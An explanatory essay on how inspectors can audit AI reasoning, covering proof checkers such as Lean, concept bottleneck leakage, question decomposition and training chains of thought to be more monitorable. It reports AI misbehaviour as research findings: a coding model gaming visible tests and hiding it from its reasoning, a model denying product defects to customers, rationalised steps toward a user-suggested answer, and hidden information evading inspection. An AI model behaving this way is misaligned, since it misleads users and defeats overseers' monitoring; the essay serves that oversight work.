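Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that are hard to solve without looking ahead, so they don't claim that Leela always looks ahead. They also followed only one line of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that Leela considers several lines and can process positions up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly with the position. According to *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), a chess network's learned preferences can override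 its look-ahead. So even if an inspector finds a search inside a network, it may not have determined the move.

Someone who reads the tree of such an engine therefore sees only part of its search. A position's score of 0.6 may reflect several moves of calculation that are not in the tree.

### Programs that a solver runs

A language model can also translate a question into a program and leave the reasoning to a computer. In *Logic-LM* (2023), the model writes the facts and rules of a problem in a formal language. A solver then derives the answer, and a final step translates the answer into English. The solver follows fixed rules, so its reasoning is faithful as long as the model translates the problem correctly.

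Suppose a company's policy is that "staff can claim travel costs if they are full-time or have worked here for a year and have their manager's approval". Dana is full-time but has no approval. A model could translate the policy in two ways:

- full-time or (one year and approval)
- (full-time or one year) and approval

To test whether Dana can claim, a solver can assume that she can't and look for a contradiction. It finds one with the first translation, so the answer is yes. With the second, the answer is no. The solver reasons correctly both times. Comparing one line of code with the policy is far easier than reading activations, but an inspector has to notice that the policy is ambiguous. The code doesn't show why the model put the brackets where it did.

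*Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) describes a newer system of this kind, in which the model is still expected to make translation errors. The paper also notes that some questions have no unique answer. When strict logic fails, the system therefore loosens the rules and looks for the point where the reasoning went wrong.

Running a program rules out one fault of written reasoning. A model can write that a triangle's longest side is 16 and then use 13, but a program that sets the side to 16 will use 16. But the program can still be a rationalisation. If Claude 3.5 Haiku had answered the cosine problem with a program that began by setting the cosine to 0.8, the computer would have multiplied that by 5 and returned 4, the answer the user had suggested. A program that calculated the cosine would have exposed the mistake. An inspector should therefore look for numbers in the code that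 don't come from the question.

### When the checker makes mistakes

Many checkers, such as software tests, human reviewers and other AI models, are less reliable than a calculator and let some wrong answers through. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. The table shows what happens to 1,000 proposals from a good proposer and from a poor one.

| Correct proposals | Correct and accepted | Wrong and accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
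|---|---|---|---|
| 300 (30%) | 300 | 14 | 4% |
| 10 (1%) | 10 | 19.8 | 66% |

In general, if a share p of proposals is correct and the checker accepts a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted answers that are wrong is

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p))

The same checker is therefore much less informative on hard problems, where few proposals are right. Letting the model keep trying until the checker accepts something doesn't help. If 1% of proposals are correct, the model would need about 34 attempts on average to get one accepted, and the accepted answer would still be wrong 66% of the time. Reducing that error rate to 1% would require a checker that accepts only about one in every 10,000 wrong answers.

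The calculation also assumes that the checker accepts the model's wrong answers no more often than it accepted the ones used to measure the 2%. If training rewards a model whenever the checker accepts its answer, the model may learn to produce the kinds of wrong answer that the checker accepts.

### What a proof checker guarantees

Formal proof is an attempt to reduce the 2% to zero. As Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, a formal proof includes every step down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic, so a computer can check them all. Lean is the most popular program for this among mathematicians, and the part of it that checks proofs is called the kernel.

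A model can find a proof by any method, including guesswork or computation that nobody can read. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argues that it doesn't matter if the model makes up nonsense, because the checker will reject it and force the model to try again.

Until recently, people had to write these proofs by hand. According to Hales, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents took 11 days to write a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers if n is greater than 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* gives the proof's length as 13 million lines. The company Axiom then directed agents to formalise the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of finite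 groups. That took 24 days and about 43.1 million lines, according to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026).

Nobody will read all that code, but an output audit doesn't require it. If the kernel works correctly and accepts a proof, the formal statement, under the definitions it uses, follows from the stated assumptions. The kernel doesn't check whether the formal statement means what its readers think it means.

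### What people still have to check

The first thing to check is the statement being proved. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). A short piece of Lean code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem for all natural numbers. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

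People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. Mistakes that make a statement easier to prove are more dangerous. If someone added the condition that the natural number a is less than zero, the theorem would apply to no numbers and the proof would be trivial. Rute (2025), writing in the Lean community's online chat, warned that an AI could make a proof look believable with something as simple as inconsistent variables placed before the theorem. He added that such tricks had been rare so far.

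The same thing can happen with software. If a company requires only a proof that a sorting program always puts its output in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list passes. The company must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, and even then the program could secretly send the list to someone else. Succinct's *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* describes a project in which a mistake in the part that people had to trust weakened one of the theorems. Claude proved the stronger version anyway, and the work exposed a bug. But Succinct found most of the problems only after building its own tool for auditing the code.

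The definitions behind a statement can take much longer to check. Fermat's Last Theorem needs only whole numbers, addition and powers, and Anthropic used a program to confirm that its statement matched the one in Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. The classification of finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, many of them in a library that AI wrote. Buzzard hadn't met anyone who claimed to have checked the definitions of the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptional cases on the list. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's agents proved it. The proof is good evidence against some mistakes, such as leaving a group off the list, which would make the theorem false. It is weaker evidence against wrongly including something, because it would still be true that every finite simple group is on the list.

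Finally, someone has to check the assumptions, because Lean lets an author add axioms or leave a placeholder where a proof should be. Rute thinks each added axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. The Fermat proof has no placeholders and uses only Lean's three standard axioms, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*.

The way the agents divided the work created another risk. Their platform checked each theorem separately, assuming that the theorems used in its proof were true. If theorem A relied on B and B relied on A, both could pass without either being proved. Anthropic therefore had the whole collection rechecked from the source code, including a test for circular dependencies.

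People had written only the one-line statement of the goal. The intermediate theorems need less human attention. On the last day, an agent approved a false lemma, and another agent found a counterexample. If nobody had noticed, the agents might have wasted time on the lemma. But they couldn't have used it in the finished proof, because the kernel wouldn't have accepted a proof of it.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper it accompanies. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, and Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary from the paper. Buzzard notes that OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with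 Lean code could easily assume that the code proves the main theorem.

Software can help with these comparisons. *KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) describes a set of AI agents that check proofs in statistics papers. The agents compare each formal statement with the paper before trying to prove it, and then take a digital fingerprint of the statement so that later changes can be detected. In three published papers, they found the known error at the step that a later correction identified. Without this system, the same model reported some statements as proved that were narrower than the ones in the paper. The comparison still relies on a model's judgement, so mistakes of the kind in the table above are still possible.

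### When the kernel is wrong

The guarantee also depends on the kernel. Kleppmann wrote in 2025 that getting an invalid proof past a proof checker was virtually impossible. In August 2026, Lean's developers published two reports on flaws that could let its kernel accept invalid proofs. De Moura (2026), who created Lean, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that AI agents are very effective at finding such flaws. The kernel's record with human users is therefore a poor guide to how reliable it will be against a model that searches for ways around it.

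Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and one command rechecks a proof with all of them. Claude wrote one of these, con-leche, under close human supervision, and proved that it is consistent, meaning that it can't accept a proof of a contradiction. The official Lean kernel checked this consistency proof, which assumes that ordinary set theory is consistent. The proof rules out programming mistakes in con-leche itself, but de Moura acknowledges that the compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could still have bugs, so another kernel does the same job in a different programming language. A false proof would have to get past all of these kernels.

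Anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check. When Buzzard tried to compile the Fermat proof, his own machine ran out of memory, so Anthropic lent him one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

### Correct for reasons nobody has read

A formal proof contains every step needed to show why a theorem is true, but a proof of 13 million lines explains very little to a person, so it doesn't settle the process audit. The mathematician Benjamin Friedman believes results that Lean has verified, but in *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) he calls that belief basically an appeal to authority. He doesn't think he knows a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Anthropic also thinks that a formal proof shouldn't replace an explanation that people can understand.

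The proof shows even less about why the model chose its route. On the sixth day of the Fermat project, a human reviewer remarked that the agents hadn't used the mathematician Barry Mazur's usually cited argument. One agent had to reread the finished statements to work out which of Mazur's arguments the agents had followed, and it concluded that the reviewer was right.

Not knowing this doesn't affect the theorem, whose truth doesn't depend on how the agents found the proof. The same goes for any task where someone can define a correct answer exactly and check for it. Nobody has a formal definition of a sound diagnosis or an honest report by an AI agent, so for these an inspector still needs to know how the system reached its decision.

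## Making decisions pass through readable steps

A proof checker can't verify a diagnosis, but a developer can still try to build a diagnostic system whose decision depends only on findings that a doctor can read. Asking a model for a chain of thought doesn't achieve this, because the model can also use the original question and its own activations when it answers. Several designs instead limit what information reaches the part of the system that makes the decision.

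### Naming the findings before deciding

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) splits a network into two parts. The first part takes a knee X-ray and scores ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The second part uses only those ten scores to grade the severity of the arthritis. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can correct that score, and the second part recalculates the grade.

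Other networks predict such findings as an extra task alongside the grade. Correcting a finding then doesn't change the grade, because the grade doesn't depend on it.

The bottleneck had little effect on accuracy. On knees, the typical error was 0.42 grades, compared with 0.44 for an ordinary network. Koh and colleagues also had networks identify 200 species of birds from 112 attributes, such as wing colour. The ordinary network had an error rate of 17.5%, compared with 19.9% for the bottleneck model when they trained both parts together and 24.0% when they trained them separately. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the attributes wrong, while linear probes on the ordinary network got 9% wrong.

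### How a "yes" can carry a hidden message

Suppose the first part gives one patient a bone-spur score of 0.51 and another 0.87, both of which mean yes. If the developers train the two parts together to get the grade right, the first part could learn to give scores near 0.51 when the knee also has an old fracture, which isn't on the list of findings, and near 0.87 when it doesn't. The second part could learn to grade the two kinds of knee differently. A doctor would read "bone spur" in both cases and wouldn't know that the fracture had affected the grade.

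Researchers call this leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed with handwritten digits that it can happen even when the first part has never trained on the final task. They removed all the fours and fives from a dataset and trained a network to score each remaining digit on two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The correct answer to both was always no, so the true labels gave no information about whether a digit was odd or even. A second network, given only the two scores, still identified digits as odd or even with 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The scores depended on how much each image looked like a 4 or a 5, which differed between odd and even digits.

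Mahinpei and colleagues also tried giving the network an extra, unnamed score to hold whatever the named concepts left out. The network didn't reliably store the missing information there, and the named scores still carried information beyond their own concepts.

### Measuring leakage

Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, define the leakage of one concept as

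(I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) / H(y)

or zero if that is negative. H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, I(c; y) is how much of that uncertainty the concept's true value removes, and I(ĉ; y) is how much the predicted score removes. Suppose a bird belongs to one of eight equally likely species, so that H(y) is 3 bits, and half of the species have black wings. Knowing whether the wings are black is worth 1 bit. If the model's score for black wings is worth 1.6 bits, the leakage is 0.6/3 = 0.2.

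Accuracy alone doesn't reveal leakage. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on pictures of simple shapes, and both got essentially every concept and every answer right. The researchers then replaced the predicted concept scores with the true values. One model still got everything right, but the other's accuracy fell to about 33%, because its second part had learned to rely on details of the scores that the true values don't have. When training that model, the researchers had put a tenth as much weight on getting the concepts right. An inspector can run the same test if true values are available. A fall in accuracy proves leakage, but a model can still have leakage if its accuracy doesn't fall.

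A common cause of leakage is a list of concepts that leaves out something the task needs. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from findings in a local biopsy. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the findings, so the model may learn to encode signs of spread in a score such as tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the tumour grade would then unknowingly change the information about spread that the second part of the model receives. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons.

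Making the second part easier to read can also make leakage worse. Developers often use a simple weighted sum for it, so that anyone can see how much each finding counted. If the true rule is more complicated than a sum, the first part can compute what the sum can't capture and pass on the result in its scores. This happened in seven of nine comparisons.

### Rounding the scores

The simplest remedy is to round each score to yes or no and train the two parts separately. Rounding turns both 0.51 and 0.87 into 1, and separate training doesn't reward the first part for encoding the answer. In *CBM-Bench*, Alshami, Agnihotri and colleagues (2026) measured almost no leakage in models that pass on only yes or no. They also measured how much accuracy these models lose on three sets of images.

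| Images | Yes or no only | Scores or vectors | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 72–73% | 70–74% | 73% |
| Pascal-Part | 52–70% | 80–83% | 89% |
| PartImageNet | 9–10% | 71–75% | 77% |

On birds, the restriction reduced accuracy by almost nothing. On PartImageNet, which has only 40 concepts for 158 object classes, it reduced accuracy by more than 60 percentage points. Even a classifier given the true value of every concept reached only about 12% there. Although the models in the middle column predicted the concepts with 98% to 99% accuracy, they must therefore have got most of their classification accuracy from information that the concept names don't cover.

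Concepts rounded to yes or no can still carry a hidden message. The bird model has 112 concepts, and eight yes-or-no answers are enough to identify one of 200 species. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts could capture a surprising amount of information about the images.

A low leakage score can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports a score of 0.0017 for one type of model, compared with 0.052 for an ordinary concept bottleneck. The first model scored lower because it predicts the answer from the image and bypasses its concepts.

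### Findings filled in after the fact

A bottleneck places the concepts before the answer in the network's wiring, but the first part can still work out the answer and derive the concepts from it. Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attribute labels. If most crows in the data had black wings, every crow got the label "black wings". A network could do well by recognising a crow and then filling in the attributes that crows usually have. The second part would turn those attributes back into "crow", so they would look like reasons for an answer the first part had already reached.

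Alshami and colleagues found evidence that this happens. They tested the models on synthetic pictures of birds with one attribute swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28% to 34% of cases, which suggests that they had memorised a set of attributes for each species. Attribution maps also showed that much of the evidence for a concept came from outside the relevant part of the picture. On Pascal-Part, where the parts are often small, less than 10% of the evidence came from the relevant part.

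This problem should affect knee X-rays less, because radiologists label the findings for each patient, and two knees with the same grade can have different findings. The quality of a readable step therefore depends on how people labelled the training data as well as on the network's design.

### Bottlenecks in language models

A language model has to deal with far more than ten findings. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a Guide Labs model with a layer of concepts just before its output. An automatic system built a library of more than 33,000 concepts from millions of documents and used it to label over a trillion tokens of training text. An additional "unknown" channel carries whatever the named concepts don't cover.

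Each token's score is exactly the sum of the contributions from the concepts and the unknown channel. If "Austin" scores 6 points, for example, an inspector might see that 3 came from a concept for Texas, 2 from one for capital cities and 1 from the unknown channel. The inspector can also turn a concept up or down and see what the model writes.

Madsen and colleagues report that the model's average benchmark scores are within about 10% of those of open models of similar size, which were trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. In their experiments, using the concepts didn't reduce performance more as models got larger, and a greater share of the larger models' predictions went through the concepts.

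This is a much more complete account of the last step than an ordinary model provides, but the concept layer comes after most of the transformer's computation. The 3 points from Texas don't show whether the model reached "Austin" in two steps or directly.

The unknown channel could also duplicate the named concepts, so that turning one of them down has little effect. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) tries to prevent this by training a linear classifier to find the concepts in the extra channel while training the channel to make that classifier fail. Like a linear probe, the classifier may miss information that a later layer can use. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) notes that models can perform substantially worse without such a channel, when the final part has to rely on the bottleneck alone.

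Text can also serve as the bottleneck. In *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026), one model describes an image in several captions, and a separate classifier decides what the image shows from the captions alone. The captions contain no decimal scores that could leak extra information, and the captioning model never trains on the classifier's task.

### Answering sub-questions separately

A similar separation is possible with written reasoning. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, asked a model whether the band The Shins formed before Paramore. The model first wrote a sub-question for each band, asking when it formed. Two fresh copies of the model, each shown only one sub-question, answered 1996 and 2004. The model then received the original question with these answers and replied yes.

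If the user had added "I think the answer is no", that sentence would not have been in the input to the copy looking up The Shins. In an ordinary chain of thought, the user's opinion stays in the model's context at every step.

The researchers tested this method, which they call factored decomposition, on 1,200 questions with a model related to Claude 1.3. They also tested a version in which the model wrote and answered its sub-questions in a single context.

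| Method | Accuracy | Answers changed by a planted mistake | Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 79.7% | – | 16.6 points |
| Chain of thought | 86.0% | 9.6% | 21.3 points |
| Sub-questions, one context | 85.6% | 28.7% | 29.1 points |
| Sub-questions, separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | 9.2 points |

With separate contexts, the model relied on its written steps much more and was less than half as susceptible to the user's suggestion. It was less susceptible because the suggestion wasn't in the contexts of the copies that answered the sub-questions. Using sub-questions in a single context had made the model more susceptible. The remaining loss of 9.2 points probably arose at the beginning and the end, where the model still received the user's whole message.

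The method lost two-thirds of the accuracy gain that a chain of thought gives over immediate answers, partly because the model sometimes wrote a sub-question that made no sense without the original question. Errors also accumulate in longer tasks. If a task has 20 steps that must all be right, and each is right 99% of the time, the result is right about 82% of the time. But an inspector can look for the wrong step and rerun it.

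These results come from one old model. A newer one might lose less accuracy, but it would also be able to do more unwritten work in answering each sub-question. Separate contexts control which information a step can use, but not how the network uses it. In a diagnosis, for example, the copy of the model that converts laboratory values doesn't need to know the patient's sex, so the system can withhold that information. The step that chooses the diagnosis may need it, and the written reasoning can still omit how it influenced the choice.

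### Training for informative text

Developers could instead keep the model's structure unchanged and train it to write more informative reasoning. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) reward a model when its chain of thought makes its output easier to predict than it is from the prompt alone. They try to increase the mutual information between the reasoning and the output, given the prompt.

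To estimate it, they have the model answer the same prompt several times and calculate how likely each output is after its own chain of thought and after each of the others. Suppose there are two chains, and an output has a probability of 0.8 after its own and 0.2 after the other. The average is 0.5, so the reward is log(0.8/0.5), or about 0.47, before an adjustment for the output's length. If the output had a probability of 0.8 after both, the reward would be log(0.8/0.8) = 0, because its own chain would predict it no better than the other.

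The model could earn this reward by inventing a private code, such as starting with "Well" whenever it is about to cheat. Anwar and colleagues therefore penalise the model for changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought. They also limit the reward for chains that are already informative, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones. Training uses no monitor, so the model can't learn to evade a particular one.

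They first tested the method on models whose reasoning had become less informative. One was a small coding model that had learned to pass the tests it could see without solving the problem, and to keep this out of its chain of thought. The method cut such cheating from 86% of its programs to 27% and raised the share of real solutions from 11% to 49%. The share of cheating that a monitor caught rose from 1.4% to 37%, while the monitor's false-alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 3.9%. Rewarding the model simply for writing more raised the share caught to only 3.9%.

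Another model had learned to deny product defects to customers. The method reduced its denials from 56% to 25% of the relevant cases, and a monitor caught 93% of the denials, up from 40%. In a third test, on a model trained to keep its reasoning short, the method recovered 56% of the lost monitorability on science questions and kept 80% of the token savings. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the lost monitorability.

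Some of these gains came from changes in behaviour. The coding model mostly started to write different reasoning that led to honest programs, and only partly became more open about cheating. That is good for users, but the reasoning improved less than the fall in cheating might suggest. The monitor still missed nearly two-thirds of the remaining cheating.

A chain of thought can predict an output perfectly without explaining how the model reached it, for example by stating the answer in advance. Anwar and colleagues checked for this by deleting copied answers from the reasoning, and their results hardly changed. Rationalisation is harder to rule out. Claude 3.5 Haiku's steps in the cosine problem were highly informative about its answer, even though the model had worked them out backwards from that answer.

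OpenAI's partial reply to this objection is that reinforcement learning favours chains of thought that help a model reach a rewarded answer, so the text should contain reasoning the model uses. But the false cosine helped the model reach the answer the user had suggested, which shows that a step can be useful to the model and still misrepresent where it came from.

Anwar and colleagues distinguish three problems with relying on a chain of thought. The text may lack the necessary information, the reader may be unable to understand it, or the reader may understand it and still draw the wrong conclusion. Their training mainly addresses missing information, which even a better monitor couldn't recover, but more informative text doesn't help if the monitor misreads it. They haven't yet shown that the gains survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion.

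### Keeping the unexplained part small

In 2023, Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture proposed applying this kind of restriction to whole systems, an approach they call cognitive emulation. A system built this way would solve problems by steps like those a person would take. It would be good at chess, for example, for the same reasons people are. Leahy and Alfour call computation that nobody can explain "magic". Developers would use as little of it as possible and keep track of where they used it.

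A system that assesses insurance claims might use ordinary software to add up the costs and check the dates, and a network only to decide whether a photograph shows water damage. The network's answer would still come from activations that nobody can read, but it would be a yes or no to a narrow question. An inspector could compare thousands of these answers with those of human assessors. If one large network decided the whole claim, the inspector would have no such small answers to check.

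One objection is that a network still produces each readable step. The best reply is that the inspector doesn't have to explain the network if they can test the step it performs. This reply is weaker if the step is broad, such as "decide whether this claim is honest", because most of the reasoning would then happen inside that step. It also assumes that the inspector can judge the whole decision by testing its steps, but mistakes can arise from how the steps fit together.

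Leahy and Alfour give few technical details for their proposal, and they ask developers to give up their main way of improving AI, which is to train larger networks on more data and let the networks find their own methods. In *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning*, Karthik, Liza and colleagues propose a smaller step in the same direction, which is to train a language model to stop its forward pass early when the next token is easy to predict. If a 96-layer model stopped after 40 layers, it would have less than half the usual depth for unwritten steps at that token, and might have to write more of them down.

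### Separating theories from answers

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues propose a different division in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. One part, the world model, would propose theories to explain the available data and estimate how probable each one is. The other, the inference machine, would use the theories to answer questions. In principle, it would calculate

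P(answer) = sum over theories of P(theory | data) × P(answer | theory)

Suppose a pump is vibrating. The world model assigns a probability of 0.7 to a worn bearing and 0.3 to a faulty sensor. If the bearing is worn, the pump has an 80% chance of failing this week, and if the sensor is faulty, a 10% chance. The overall probability of failure this week is 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.59. An engineer can see that this depends mostly on the bearing and inspect it.

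Separating the parts also makes it harder for a preferred answer to influence the theories, since the world model estimates each theory's probability from the data alone. Bengio and colleagues suggest using such a system as a safeguard that estimates how likely another AI's proposed action is to cause harm.

Real problems have far too many theories to list, so neural networks would have to approximate these probabilities. The 0.7 would then be as unreadable as the scores in AlphaZero's search tree. Bengio and colleagues expect the estimates to approach the correct probabilities as the networks get more computation, but an inspector would still need to know how close they are in a particular case. The inspector could compare past estimates with what happened, since events given a probability of 0.59 should occur about 59% of the time. This check works for pumps, but not for catastrophes that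 have never happened, because there are no past outcomes to compare with the estimates.

### When separation makes auditing easier

Parisini and colleagues recommend that before building a bottleneck, developers train several classifiers to make the decision from the true values of the concepts, starting with a simple one. If even the most complex classifier does badly, the concepts don't contain enough information for the task. A strict bottleneck will then perform poorly, and a loose one will probably leak. If nobody can supply the missing concepts, Parisini and colleagues conclude that the task isn't suited to this approach.

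Arthritis grading suits this design because radiologists already base the grade on the listed findings. They can also check each finding against the X-ray without knowing how the network detected it. If the second part receives only yes-or-no findings, or measurements no finer than those radiologists record, an auditor can check the findings and the grading rule separately. This separation is much less useful if the second part also receives the X-ray, or if nobody can check the findings.

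Few of the decisions that worry safety inspectors depend on a known set of considerations. Nobody has a complete list of what could lead an AI agent to conceal a mistake, for example. A developer who tried to restrict the decision to an incomplete list would get a less capable agent, or one whose decision still depended on considerations outside the list. Separation can still help with parts of the agent's work. A developer could have a fresh copy of the model write the report from the test logs alone, without seeing the conversation in which the agent was told that the project had to succeed. The inspector could then compare that report with the agent's own.
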